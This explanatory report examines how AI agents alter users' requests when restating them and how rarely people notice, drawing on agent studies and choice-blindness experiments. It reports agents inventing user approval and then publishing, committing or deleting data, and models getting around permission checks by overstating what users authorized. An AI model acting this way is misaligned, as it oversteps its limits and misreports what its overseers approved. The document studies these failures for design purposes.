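# Can users reliably notice when an AI restates their request with invented premises?

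## Altered restatements and what a user must do to catch one

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for a person, such as booking a room, editing code or buying shoes. Ordinary instructions leave a lot out, so the agent has to work out what the person meant. Before it acts, it often gives a *restatement*, which is its interpretation of the request in its own words. A good restatement gives the user a chance to catch a misunderstanding while it is still easy to fix.

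An *altered restatement* adds, drops or changes something that matters to the request. One kind of addition is an *invented premise*, which is a reason, fact, requirement or approval that the agent attributes to the user without basis in what the user said. If the user doesn't correct the restatement, the agent acts on the altered version and appears to have the user's agreement.

### Where agents restate requests

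Coding agents restate a user's request in their plans, even if no sentence begins with "you want", because every step depends on how the agent interpreted the request. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model reads files and writes a proposal. It cannot edit the source until the user approves, unless the session lets it bypass permissions. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists the user's possible answers as two kinds of approval and "No, keep planning". *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) describes a similar read-only stage in Google's command-line agent, which asks about the user's goals and then proposes a strategy for review. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026), a study of 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, paraphrases one user who spent a long time on a plan because the agent kept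 proposing unnecessary parts, including a new email service for a project that already had one.

Confirmation prompts are shorter and come just before an action. Users of ChatGPT Work, an agent that OpenAI introduced in *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026), can "approve important actions" while it works. Rosenberg's *CHEQ* (2025), a proposed internet standard for human confirmation, gives an example of how such prompts could help. A traveller and an agent discuss at length whether to fly business or coach. The traveller, who wants coach, says "go ahead and book it", and the agent books business class. A one-line prompt naming the fare class before payment would have given the traveller a chance to stop the booking.

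The text a user approves can remain on record after the task ends. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a specification for purchases by AI agents, a shopping agent works out what the user wants and assembles a "mandate", which the user signs on a screen controlled by deterministic code. The mandate can later serve as evidence in a dispute. Cryptography protects it against changes after signing, but not against the agent misreading the request, a step the specification leaves out of scope. A user who will be absent instead signs a set of constraints, and the agent shops within them. A sample mandate in AP2's *A2A extension*, which belongs to an earlier version, pairs the sentence "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" with a field that requires the purchase to be refundable, and the message doesn't show whether the user asked for that. Software teams keep similar records, such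 as the log described in Anthropic's *Plan mode*, which holds each plan and who accepted it.

On long tasks, agents also restate requests to themselves. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session nears the limit, the software replaces the history with a summary, which engineers call compaction. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, when a scripted message told it to carry on, it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. In 28 of those 30, the summary had lost the instruction. One summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, but OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini also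 lost such instructions in further tests, keeping as many as 98% in one setting and under 7% in another. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) reports that in real coding sessions, compaction drops instructions about how to work and what not to do 6 times more often than specifications of what to build.

Stored memories carry restatements from one conversation into the next. ChatGPT can show users a summary of what it remembers about them, and they can type corrections into it, but OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* warns that the summary may omit details. The most casual restatement is an aside in finished work, such as "as you asked, I kept it under budget".

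When an AI presents a plan or prompt, it waits for the user's answer. The *confirmation step* is the point where the user sees the restatement and can accept or correct it. Compaction summaries, memories and asides often have no confirmation step, so the user has to notice the change by chance or go looking for it.

### The Harbour Room example

Suppose a user writes, "Cancel Thursday's booking at the Harbour Room if it's free to cancel, and find somewhere quieter for about twelve." The agent answers, "You want to cancel Thursday's Harbour Room booking because it is too expensive, and find a cheaper, quieter room for twelve. You have approved the cancellation fee."

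The answer reads smoothly and gets much right, including the venue, the day and the wish for quiet, but it also contains five changes.

| Kind of change | The user's words | The agent's words | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented reason | (nothing about price) | "because it is too expensive" | The agent weighs every later choice by price |
| Added requirement | "somewhere quieter" | "a cheaper, quieter room" | It passes over a quiet room at the same price |
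| Dropped condition | "if it's free to cancel" | (nothing) | It cancels whatever the terms are |
| Hardened estimate | "about twelve" | "for twelve" | It books a room with no thirteenth seat |
| Invented approval | (no agreement to pay) | "You have approved the cancellation fee" | The user pays a fee they meant to avoid |

The reason, the requirement and the approval are invented premises. The AI left out part of what the user did say when it dropped the condition and stated the estimate as certain.

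Some of these changes are much easier to see than others. The user can see the false approval on the screen and object to it. The dropped condition leaves nothing on the screen, so the user can find it only by remembering the original request or rereading it. The hardened estimate differs from the original by only one small word, but losing a hedge can mislead people badly. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) describes a hypothetical minister who reads an AI summary without hedges and takes their absence for a sign of urgency.

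The changes also make each other more plausible. "Too expensive" makes "cheaper" sound natural, and the false approval takes the place of the missing condition. If the user objects only to the fee, the agent will still be looking for cheaper rooms.

### What does not count as an invented premise

Agents cannot avoid going beyond the user's words. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says a model working as an agent should fill in missing details on its own while keeping real-world side effects under control. The user in the example never wrote that the quieter place should be free on Thursday, but an agent that searches for Thursday makes a *reasonable inference* because the new room replaces a Thursday booking. The request gives no such basis for an assumption about price.

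How much basis an assumption needs depends partly on the consequences of guessing wrong. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells the assistant to consider which actions are sensitive to assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask questions where appropriate. A wrong guess about the day is easy to correct if the agent has only searched, but one about the fee costs money as soon as the agent cancels.

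An *openly stated assumption* can have the same content as an invented premise. "I'm assuming you'd like to spend less than at the Harbour Room; tell me if not" may be as mistaken as "you want a cheaper room". But in the first, the agent presents the idea as its own, so the user can see that it needs checking.

A false belief can also come from the user. Suppose the user had written "cancel it, it's free until Wednesday", but the venue charges from Monday. An agent that repeats this has restated the request faithfully, so the user would find no discrepancy by comparing the two texts. The user needs an agent that checks the claim and objects. *XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested for this by adding plausible but wrong suggestions, in the style of "I think the issue is in...", to tasks from six benchmarks and running five models on them. Scores fell in 29 of the 30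 combinations of model and benchmark, in the worst case from 67.4 to 36.0.

It is a separate failure when an AI restates a request faithfully but then does something different. Departures from the expected course of work, such as an approved plan, make up 11.5% of the 6,623 failure reports that Mittal and colleagues collected. A user would not catch these by checking the plan, even perfectly.

A premise can be true and still be invented, because the test is what the user said. Suppose the user did find the Harbour Room too expensive but never mentioned it. "Because it is too expensive" is then a correct guess, but still an invented premise. *The Personalization Mirage* (2026) makes the same distinction in its benchmark, where each of 150 fictional users has a true profile of 15 attributes but has told the assistant only three facts, so researchers can tell a supported claim from a lucky guess.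 A lucky guess should count as an error when measuring agents, since the agent would have written the same sentence to a user who was happy with the price. Studies that measure users should probably leave it out, because a user who accepts it may have nothing they want to change.

Approvals are harder. Suppose the user once told the agent that they would rather lose a deposit than sit through a loud dinner. They would probably accept a fee, but they have not accepted this one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* that "A preference does not imply authorization", and give the example of a person who dislikes sales pitches but has never told the assistant to reject them. The agent could accurately remind the user of the old remark and ask whether it applies here.

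Or suppose the agent had offered to cancel and pay the fee, and the user had replied "send me the receipt". The user never said yes, but the reply only makes sense if the agent goes ahead. Such replies are common. Chen and colleagues examined 395 proposals that assistants made in real chat logs and found that users explicitly accepted 7%, went along with another 41% without saying yes, and did not respond to 24%. They draw on the theory of grounding in conversation, in which a proposal becomes common ground only once the other party has given enough evidence of understanding and accepting it. On that view, "send me the receipt" plausibly counts as accepting this one fee, but it does not support a stored memory that the user approves cancellation fees. A reply on another subject would support neither. Yet in the agents that Chen and colleagues audited, 86–100% of the unaccepted proposals that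 reached memory appeared there as confirmed facts.

### Read, notice, correct

To stop an altered restatement, a user has to read it, notice the change and correct it. Each of these depends on the one before, so the chances multiply:

correction rate = P(read) × P(notice, given read) × P(correct, given noticed)

The *correction rate* is the share of altered restatements that users notice and correct. The formula without its last factor gives the *detection rate*, the share that users notice, whether or not they say so. *Acceptance* means letting a restatement stand, whether the user missed the change or noticed it and said nothing.

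In a made-up example, 60% of users read the Harbour Room answer, half of those notice the false approval, and 80% of those who notice object to it. The correction rate is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.24, so about three in four users end up paying the fee. Making it effortless to object would raise the last factor to 1, but the correction rate would rise only to 0.30. Raising the share who notice from 0.5 to 0.9 would bring it to 0.43. The correction rate can't exceed its smallest factor, so designers have reason to identify that factor before redesigning anything. If an answer contains five changes, each needs its own calculation, because a user who notices the fee may still miss that "about" was dropped.

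Each factor has its own causes and remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse. For instance, printing the original request beside the restatement makes comparison easier but gives people more to read.

To catch an altered restatement in time, a user has to see it before the agent acts on it. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, includes cases where users cannot tell what an agent is doing or plans to do next, and cases where they regain control only after consequential actions have begun. Even a careful user in that position cannot read the restatement in time. Default settings also matter. On Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, Claude Code normally starts in a mode where a second model reviews actions in place of the user and the software nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions.

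To notice an altered restatement, a user must remember or reread the original request and compare the two. The worst changes may also be the hardest to spot. When Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate kinds of agent failure, the kinds they rated as more severe were also those they thought harder to notice. These ratings are opinions from 14 to 17 people per kind, and nobody tested whether the raters would have missed anything. People who had experienced a failure thought it easier to notice than people who had only read about it did.

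To correct a restatement, a user needs a way to object and must be willing to use it. In Claude Code, approving a plan takes one choice from a menu, while changing it means telling the agent what is wrong or opening the plan in a text editor. Agents may also mishandle a user's silence. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) describes a type of user who lets a wrong inference stand, and explains that agents struggle with such users because they tend to settle on the first plausible interpretation. An agent can't tell whether a silent user missed the change or chose not to mention it.

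Researchers can separate the two by inserting *planted changes*, deliberate alterations meant to test whether people catch them, and then asking each person what they saw. They also need to include some faithful restatements to measure *false alarms*, which are objections to restatements that were right. An interface that made people suspicious of everything would have a high correction rate, but it would also produce false alarms and be miserable to use.

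## How often AI systems attribute to users things they never said

The correction rate is only half of the risk. The other half is the *alteration rate*, the share of restatements that agents alter in the first place:

share of requests that go ahead altered = alteration rate × (1 − correction rate)

At the correction rate of 0.24 from the made-up example above, an agent that altered 2% of its restatements would go ahead on the wrong version of about 1.5% of requests. One that altered 40% would do so for about 30%, too often for people to keep using it. Researchers and developers have measured several rates that resemble the alteration rate, and their figures range from under 0.01% to 100%, mostly because they count different things.

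### Claims about users that nothing supports

The largest count comes from MirageBench, the benchmark in *The Personalization Mirage*. Each of its fictional users has told the assistant three facts. Twelve models from seven families carried out six tasks for every user, such as choosing a birthday gift or describing the user's home. A separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, then identified every claim about the user, 143,616 in all, and put each into one of four classes.

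| Class | Meaning | Example of a claim | What the user had said | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Repeats what the user said | The user enjoys rock climbing | Went climbing last weekend and loved it | 25.9% |
| Reasonable | Adds one common-sense step | The user might be a night owl | Was still watching anime at 4 a.m. | 32.5% |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | The user's home has a modern, functional design | Works as a software engineer | 10.5% |
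| Fabricated | Has no basis | The user wants to meet someone who shares a passion for adventure | Climbs and has a cat | 31.1% |

The researchers counted stereotyped and fabricated claims as unsupported. These made up 35% of claims for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 49% for the worst, the small open-weight Qwen3-8B. One human annotator labelled 400 of the claims without seeing the judge's labels and agreed with the judge 95% of the time on whether a claim was supported.

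On this scale, "because it is too expensive" in the Harbour Room example would be rated fabricated, and searching for a room on Thursday would be rated reasonable. The scale is less useful for catching what an agent leaves out. "For twelve" might well be rated grounded, and a dropped condition isn't a claim, so a count of this kind could miss both.

The 35–49% range is far higher than the rate at which agents misstate requests, because several of the tasks invite invention. Someone who asks for a dating profile or a letter of recommendation wants the model to write things they haven't said. A convincing letter needs achievements, and three casual facts about a person's job, hobbies and pets rarely include any. The share of unsupported claims was 27% for the gift task, 48% for the letter and 58% for the description of the user's home.

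The scoring also raises the figure. The judge could not treat the request as evidence, so if a user asked for a weekend itinerary and the model wrote that the user was planning a weekend trip, the claim counted as unsupported, even though it would be correct in a restatement. The researchers acknowledge that their rate is an upper bound for tasks like this.

A side test in the same paper is closer to what a confirmation prompt does. The researchers gave each model the three facts, asked it to list what it could reasonably infer, and had it mark each item as stated or inferred. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the items incorrect, depending on the model. "Incorrect" may not be quite the same test as "unsupported", but the difference from the main test is probably too large for that to explain. Given the same facts, the same models invented much less when asked to list and label what they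 could infer. This is encouraging for prompts that only restate the request. The rate could be higher when agents restate requests within plans and finished work, where they are writing for another purpose.

Each model also audited its own answers. Qwen3-8B classed 13% of its claims as unsupported, while the judge classed 49% of them that way. Kimi K2.5 classed 58% of its claims as unsupported, compared with the judge's 43%. Across the 12 models, those that reported less invention tended to invent more, with a rank correlation of −0.60. But 12 models is a very small sample, and the confidence interval runs from −0.90 to +0.06, so there may be no relationship. Either way, a low self-reported rate is a poor reason to choose one model over another.

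Self-audits did better at comparing answers from the same model. When one answer came from the half with the most unsupported claims and the other from the half with the fewest, the audit gave the first answer the higher score 58% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. An agent could use these scores to decide which of its own restatements to check again.

### Rewriting that shifts what people said

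A model that rewrites someone's text has less opportunity to invent content. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether models preserve meaning in such rewrites. They gave nine models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. They told the models to turn the arguments into social media posts or improve the existing posts, and explicitly instructed them to preserve the original's voice and meaning. They then used classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) and compared the scores before and after rewriting.

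The models still shifted the opinions expressed in people's posts. When Google's Gemma 3 12B improved posts, it shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". The other models showed much the same pattern, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no clear shift. These results cover only rewrites that stayed on the author's side of the issue, so a user who checked only whether the new post was still for or against would have accepted all of them.

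The paper opens with an imagined example of such a change. A user writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for education, and the improved version begins "Let's embrace the potential of AI". This drops the user's "might", just as "about" was dropped from "about twelve".

Tsirtsis and colleagues measured the average size of the shift, which doesn't show how many posts the models altered. Small changes to every post could produce the same average as large changes to a few. Shifts in opposite directions also cancel out, so a model with an average near zero could still be changing a lot of posts. The users in this scenario had asked for a better post, which some people would take to mean a more forceful one. That could justify some of the shift, but it wouldn't justify a similar shift by an agent that is only restating a request.

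Neither study counts what models leave out, but *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (2026) does so for agents' replies. Across eight models, its checker found an average of 0.73 errors and 0.68 omissions per reply by default. With an added message giving explicit requirements for the reply, errors fell to 0.53 and omissions to 0.54. These figures cover replies in general, so they don't measure how often models alter restatements. But if restatements are at all similar, a study that counted only additions would miss nearly half of the faults.

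### Memories that lose their hedges

Chen and colleagues found memory systems storing unaccepted proposals as confirmed facts. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, found that they also store hedged remarks as confirmed facts.

Kwon tested mem0 and LangMem, two products that extract facts from conversations and store them. In ten constructed cases, someone casually passed on word that a colleague, Alice, had been promoted to administrator. Both products rewrote this every time as an unqualified statement about her access rights. A control system that stored each message word for word never did.

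To test whether the wording of a memory mattered, Kwon had five models decide which of Alice's access requests to grant. Alice only had permission to view things. When the memory stated that she was an administrator, all five models wrongly granted 81% of the requests. When it said she was "probably" one, two models wrongly granted none, and the other three granted between 24% and 40%. Labelling the flat assertion as something "a user states" made little or no difference to four of the five. The models' decisions seemed to depend much more on how confident the sentence sounded than on where it came from.

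The ten hand-built cases show that memory products can turn a user's tentative remark into a definite statement without an attacker or a faulty model, since both products did so in normal operation. Ten cases built by hand can't establish how often this happens in ordinary conversations.

Once an AI system stores an invented detail about a user in memory, the detail may stay there. In a MirageBench pilot, GPT-5.5's list of inferred attributes about a user grew from about 18 to 125 over eight rounds of conversation. The pilot had only two fictional users, and it instructed models to keep earlier entries unless a new message directly contradicted them, so some growth was inevitable. Yet GPT-5.5 kept "urban professional lifestyle" even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

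### Guessing instead of asking

When a request leaves something out, an agent can ask about it, state an assumption or just guess. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, October 2026) reports how three research agents choose between these. Research agents search for sources and write long, cited answers. The researchers took questions from three benchmarks and removed the scope, the exact technical terms, the user's preferences about the answer, or all three.

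When the agents recognised that something was missing, they usually assumed an answer. They stated an assumption more often than they asked the user in 35 of the 36 combinations of agent, benchmark and type of omission. The exception was GPT-5.4 on the vaguest questions from one benchmark, where it asked in 18% of cases and stated an assumption in 8%.

On the vague questions, 74% of GPT-5.4's answers showed no sign that anything was missing, compared with 87% and 93% for the other two agents. One question was originally about a drug for bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the mention of surgery was removed, the agent's answer drifted towards bleeding in the lungs.

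The agents in this study answered a different question without claiming that the user had asked it, so these percentages don't measure how often agents invent premises. They do suggest that some invented premises come from gaps in the request that the agent didn't notice. An agent that hasn't noticed a gap can't present its guess as a guess, so if it restates the request, it is likely to include the guess as part of what the user wanted. Some interfaces make agents ask first, but these agents had to decide for themselves whether to ask.

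### Coding agents that approve their own proposals

The clearest cases of invented approval come from programmers. In January 2026, Gareth Dwyer asked Claude Code to preview a draft article and list its five worst errors. As Dwyer recounts in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code* (2026), the agent listed five bad typos, then wrote that they were all intentional and added "Please deploy." It then published the article with the typos. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" That reply is an altered restatement in the strict sense, because it gives a false account of Dwyer's request. Dwyer had turned off Claude Code's permission prompts, so the agent could publish without asking him to confirm.

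*Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, April 2026) describes a Reddit user whose agent gave itself the instruction "Tear down the H100 too", referring to a powerful AI chip, and then said the instruction came from the user. Another agent asked "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval.

In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, a LessWrong forum post, two people describe agents that were monitoring the training of AI models. The agents wrote themselves messages labelled as coming from a human, then changed their monitoring to comply. A commenter's agent offered to save some work and answered "Yes, please commit" on the user's behalf. The commenter interrupted to say they hadn't typed that. This agent agreed that the message wasn't the user's and said it had changed nothing, whereas Dwyer's agent had insisted that its message was the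 user's.

An agent can also mistake another agent's opinion for the user's permission. One report in *cluster tracker*, a personal list of bug reports from May 2026, describes a helper agent that recommended a deletion. The main agent treated the recommendation as authorisation and deleted about 120 GB of data.

People disagree about the cause. Dwyer first blamed the harness, the software that passes messages to the model and runs its tools. If the harness labels the model's own notes as user messages, the model could attribute them to the user. Several readers doubted this explanation because people had reported similar problems with other interfaces and models, including ChatGPT's website. Dwyer added their doubts to the article, along with the observation that the fault seems to appear when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can process.

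Commenters on LessWrong mostly explained these false attributions by how the model works. A language model learns to continue all kinds of text, including the user's side of a conversation, and hidden markers indicate whose turn it is. If the model loses track of the markers, it may write the user's next message itself. One commenter had a worse worry, that models might come to infer permission that users never gave, because this lets them take shortcuts without disobeying anyone. Nobody has offered evidence that this is happening.

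The best evidence on the cause comes from Cursor, a different coding product, because its staff investigated a case. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript and treat it*, a May 2026 bug report, a user says that after the agent offered options A, B and C, a message in Chinese meaning "I choose B" appeared as if the user had sent it, and the agent acted on it. Cursor's staff confirmed two known bugs. Cursor's software was wrongly telling the model to continue after complete replies, and the model was repeating the labels that mark a user's turn, which made its own text look like the user's.

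So in at least one case, both explanations were right. However, the Cursor user was running Claude Opus 4.7, so the well-documented cases cover two products but only one family of models. The evidence about other models is second-hand.

Developers can fix this before anyone settles the cause by having software accept approval only if the user typed or clicked it. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code so that notices from background tasks tell the model that no human input has occurred.

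These reports don't show how often the fault occurs. Dwyer saw it a few times in one day and then not again for months, and suspects that people notice it only when an agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

### What system cards measure

Developers are better placed to count these cases because they hold the logs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September to report the company's tests of the new models, comes closest to covering this problem. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, "sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized". It also found very rare cases of the model starting helper agents with permission checks turned off. Together, these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (individual model outputs).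 The card's summary gives no separate figure for overstated authorisation.

That number is reassuring about serious misbehaviour, but it isn't a good estimate of how often AI systems misstate users' requests. Most completions probably contain no account of what the user authorised, so the fault cannot occur in them. Monitoring aimed at dangerous behaviour may also miss an error as mundane as falsely saying that the user wants a cheaper room. And a long task can involve hundreds of completions. If each had an independent 0.01% chance of a fault, a task with 500 completions would have about a 5% chance of at least one fault.

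Anthropic also reports that the model "hallucinates inputs" less often than its predecessors. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the results for an earlier model, the company's test for this checks whether a model claims to have tools it was never given or makes up the content of missing inputs. A model could do well on this test and still invent a user's reasons.

### No measured rate for restatements

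No published study appears to have collected real restatements, compared them with what the users wrote, and counted the alterations. Without such a study, no range for how often restatements alter a request is defensible. The 35–49% from MirageBench is too high for a plain confirmation prompt, and Anthropic's 0.01% is not a share of restatements.

The nearest substitute is the 0.7–4.6% error rate from the MirageBench listing test, but that rate is per claim, and a restatement usually contains several claims. If each restatement made five claims, each with an independent 0.7% chance of being wrong, about 3% of restatements would contain an error. At 4.6% per claim, about 21% would. These are rough numbers for planning, and they exclude dropped conditions. They also come from fictional users with three short facts each, while a real request may follow an hour of conversation.

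A team that builds a confirmation step can measure how often its system attributes to users things they never said by sampling logged restatements and checking each against the user's messages. The sample has to be fairly large. If the team checks 300 restatements and finds nothing wrong, the true rate could still be about 1%, or ten faulty restatements a day in a product that makes a thousand.

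## How often people accept a false version of their own answer

The harm from ten faulty restatements a day would depend on how many of them users stop. Psychologists have run experiments close to this situation since 2005. They ask a person a question, secretly change the answer, and hand it back as the person's own. Many people accept the false answer and even explain why they gave it. Psychologists call this failure to notice a change to one's own choice or answer *choice blindness*.

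Most of these experiments count the people who object, so what the papers call detection is usually closer to the correction rate.

### Swapped photographs

The original experiment used card tricks. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. Three of the 15 trials contained a swap, which worked like this:

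1. The experimenter holds up two photographs. Behind each one is a hidden photograph of the other face.
2. The participant points to the face they prefer.
3. The experimenter lays the photographs face down and slides the hidden one across the table, covering the chosen one with a sleeve.
4. The participant picks up the photograph of the face they rejected and explains why they chose it.

The photograph was out of sight for about two seconds. Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. The researchers counted any sign that something had gone wrong, even if the participant didn't say that the faces had changed. Participants had two seconds, five seconds or unlimited time to choose. Even those who had unlimited time and saw dissimilar faces noticed no more than 27% of the swaps.

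The researchers then interviewed everyone, starting with "What did you think about the experiment?" and ending with a full explanation of the trick. People who said they had noticed something like it looked through their photographs and picked out the ones they thought were swapped. Counting every swap they identified, even when they also picked unswapped photographs, raised the detection rate to at most 26%. If the interviewers had stopped after asking whether anything seemed odd, they would have added only one swap to the original 46, so a detection rate depends a lot on how hard researchers press for it.

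Independent raters compared people's explanations of swapped and unswapped choices and found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some people praised features found only in the face they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had chosen, such as her smile, while holding a photograph of a woman who wasn't smiling.

Of the participants who missed every swap, 84% believed they would notice one. Asking users whether they would catch a bad restatement is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

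### Reversed opinions

People have little reason to remember which of two strangers they preferred. They are better at rejecting false versions of their moral opinions, but not by as much as one might hope.

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general moral principles, and the rest rated current issues such as government surveillance of email. When a participant turned the page, a paper slip with some of the statements stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed statements with the opposite meanings underneath. The ratings stayed in place, so a person who had strongly agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to strongly agree that it should be allowed to.

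The participant then read three statements aloud, two of which had been reversed. After each one, the experimenter summed up the participant's view ("so you do agree that...") and asked for an explanation. For the two reversed statements, this summary was nearly a spoken restatement of the participant's answer with the meaning reversed.

People objected to 41% of the reversals at the time. The figure was 47% including cases where people said only afterwards that something had felt wrong. The researchers left out ratings of exactly 5, because reversing a statement doesn't change a neutral opinion. Of all participants, 69% accepted at least one of their two reversals, and 53% argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

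Almost nobody suspected a trick. People who caught a reversal assumed they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. Users of an agent may also blame themselves, for instance for wording the request badly. They would still fix the restatement but wouldn't report a fault, so a developer who relied on complaints would underestimate how often the agent gets requests wrong.

### Altered witness statements

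Experiments in which researchers alter witnesses' reports of what they remember are useful for judging how well users can check a restatement from memory.

In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Stille, Norin and Sikström (2017) showed 54 people a four-minute film of a kidnapping. Participants then marked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it, such as "The older man wears glasses", on a 96 mm line. While participants were busy with other things, an experimenter peeled off a sticker carrying their marks and drew new ones underneath. The experimenter altered three of each participant's answers by an average of 56 mm, enough to change what the answer meant. A second experimenter then went through ten answers aloud, telling the participant, for example, "you disagree with that", and asking why.

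Participants corrected 61% of the 161 altered answers, but 72% of participants left at least one uncorrected. As in the park, people who made corrections mostly blamed themselves. One apologised for having been "sloppy". Only eight people suspected that someone had tampered with their answers, and five of those mentioned it only when asked at the end.

The corrections were also slightly off. Only 17% of the corrected marks landed exactly where the participant had first put them, and 64% shifted towards the false answer. The shifts were small, about 8 mm on average, and some random error is expected when people try to mark the same point twice, but it would not lean so strongly towards the false answer. A user who corrects an agent's restatement could likewise end up with a request partway between the original and the agent's version.

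Results for police-style line-ups vary widely. *(Choice) Blind Justice* (Cochran, Greenspan and colleagues, 2018) describes a field study by Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach in which two strangers chatted with passers-by in a city centre. The passers-by later tried to pick each stranger out of six photographs, and the researchers switched one of their choices. More than 40% failed to notice. But Stille and colleagues report that when Sagana and colleagues used films of staged crimes instead, people missed either 6% of the switches or none. Nobody has a convincing explanation for the difference.

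Other witness experiments don't provide a clear rate at which people accept altered answers. In *Consequences of Choice Blindness on Memory* (Cochran, 2015), 180 students saw a slideshow of a theft and answered ten questions on 15-point scales. They then reviewed their answers, three of which had been shifted by four points. Cochran, Greenspan, Bogart and Loftus published two similar online experiments in 2016, one on details of a crime and one on identifying a suspect. They were mainly interested in what people remembered later. Stille and colleagues point out that the experiment on details used a loose measure of detection, so it doesn't show clearly how many people noticed.

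People do not always notice changes to their answers about themselves. Cochran describes a study in which researchers moved two answers on a 90-item checklist of psychological symptoms by two points each on a five-point scale. Both changes were accepted by 63% of participants. But Stille and colleagues report that when another team altered people's answers about their own past misconduct, people missed only 10% of the changes. The experimenter in that study had taken the questionnaires out of the room for ten minutes, which may have made people suspicious. People may also be surer about whether they once broke a rule than about how often they worry.

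### Swapped preferences between AI responses

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports an experiment in which 50 people recruited online did a job that AI companies pay for when they train models. They read part of a conversation and chose the better of two possible AI responses. Each person judged 20 pairs. After four of these, the next page showed the response they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one", and asked them to explain their choice in writing. The response they had actually chosen was no longer on the screen.

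Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps and accepted the other 91% (95% confidence interval: 86% to 94%). Of the 50 participants, 39 accepted all four of their swaps. All 18 objections came from the other 11, who together still accepted more than half of their 44 swaps.

One participant compared two answers to the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that mentioned the planet Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information".

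Wu also sorted the written explanations by which response they described.

| What the explanation described | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| The response the person had really chosen | 34.5% |
| The false response on the page | 21% |
| Neither in particular ("Good response. I like it") | 35.5% |
| The swap itself | 9% |

Wu interprets the explanations in the top row as a sign that people detected the swap without being aware of it. They may instead have written from memory without properly reading the page. Either way, in about a third of cases people remembered enough about their real choice to catch the swap, but missed it because they never compared what they remembered with what was on the screen.

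Two language models checked the explanations for objections, counting only explicit statements that the displayed response was not the one the person had chosen. Someone who only complained that the response was poor was counted as having missed the swap. The two models agreed on every case. The test is simple enough that errors in applying it are unlikely to explain much of the 91%.

The figure is still a bad estimate of how often users would accept an altered restatement, for several reasons. The participants hadn't written either response, and their choice would never affect them. Many of their preferences were probably weak, since they agreed with the existing labels for these pairs only 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Some pairs may also have been very similar, because the selection rule required only about a tenth of the text to differ. Nothing suggested that the page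 might be wrong, and participants couldn't look back at the pair.

A person who writes "cancel it if it's free to cancel" chose those words for a reason and can usually scroll up to see them. But Wu's experiment shows that people can read a plausible text labelled as their own choice, and even write about it, without checking whether the label is true. Confirmation prompts also show users plausible text labelled as theirs.

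### People who notice and say nothing

These low figures partly reflect people who noticed the changes but stayed silent. In Wu's experiment, 20 of the 50 participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected to one but described them in a questionnaire at the end. The other 30 gave no sign of noticing at any point, and they saw 120 of the 200 swaps. Even if the 20 aware participants had noticed every swap they saw, people would still have missed 60% of the total.

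The strongest evidence that people notice a swap without saying so comes from Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They ran two computer versions of the original experiment with 64 people, one using colour photographs and the other black-and-white faces. Each person saw 30 pairs, eight of them swapped. After each swap, the wrong picture stayed on the screen for five seconds before the participant explained the choice aloud. Afterwards, the researchers revealed the trick and asked people to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

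| | Colour photographs | Faces |
|---|---|---|
| Swaps that people reported at the time | 56% | 60% |
| Unreported swaps that people picked out later | 83% | 29% |
| Swaps reported at either point | 92% | 72% |

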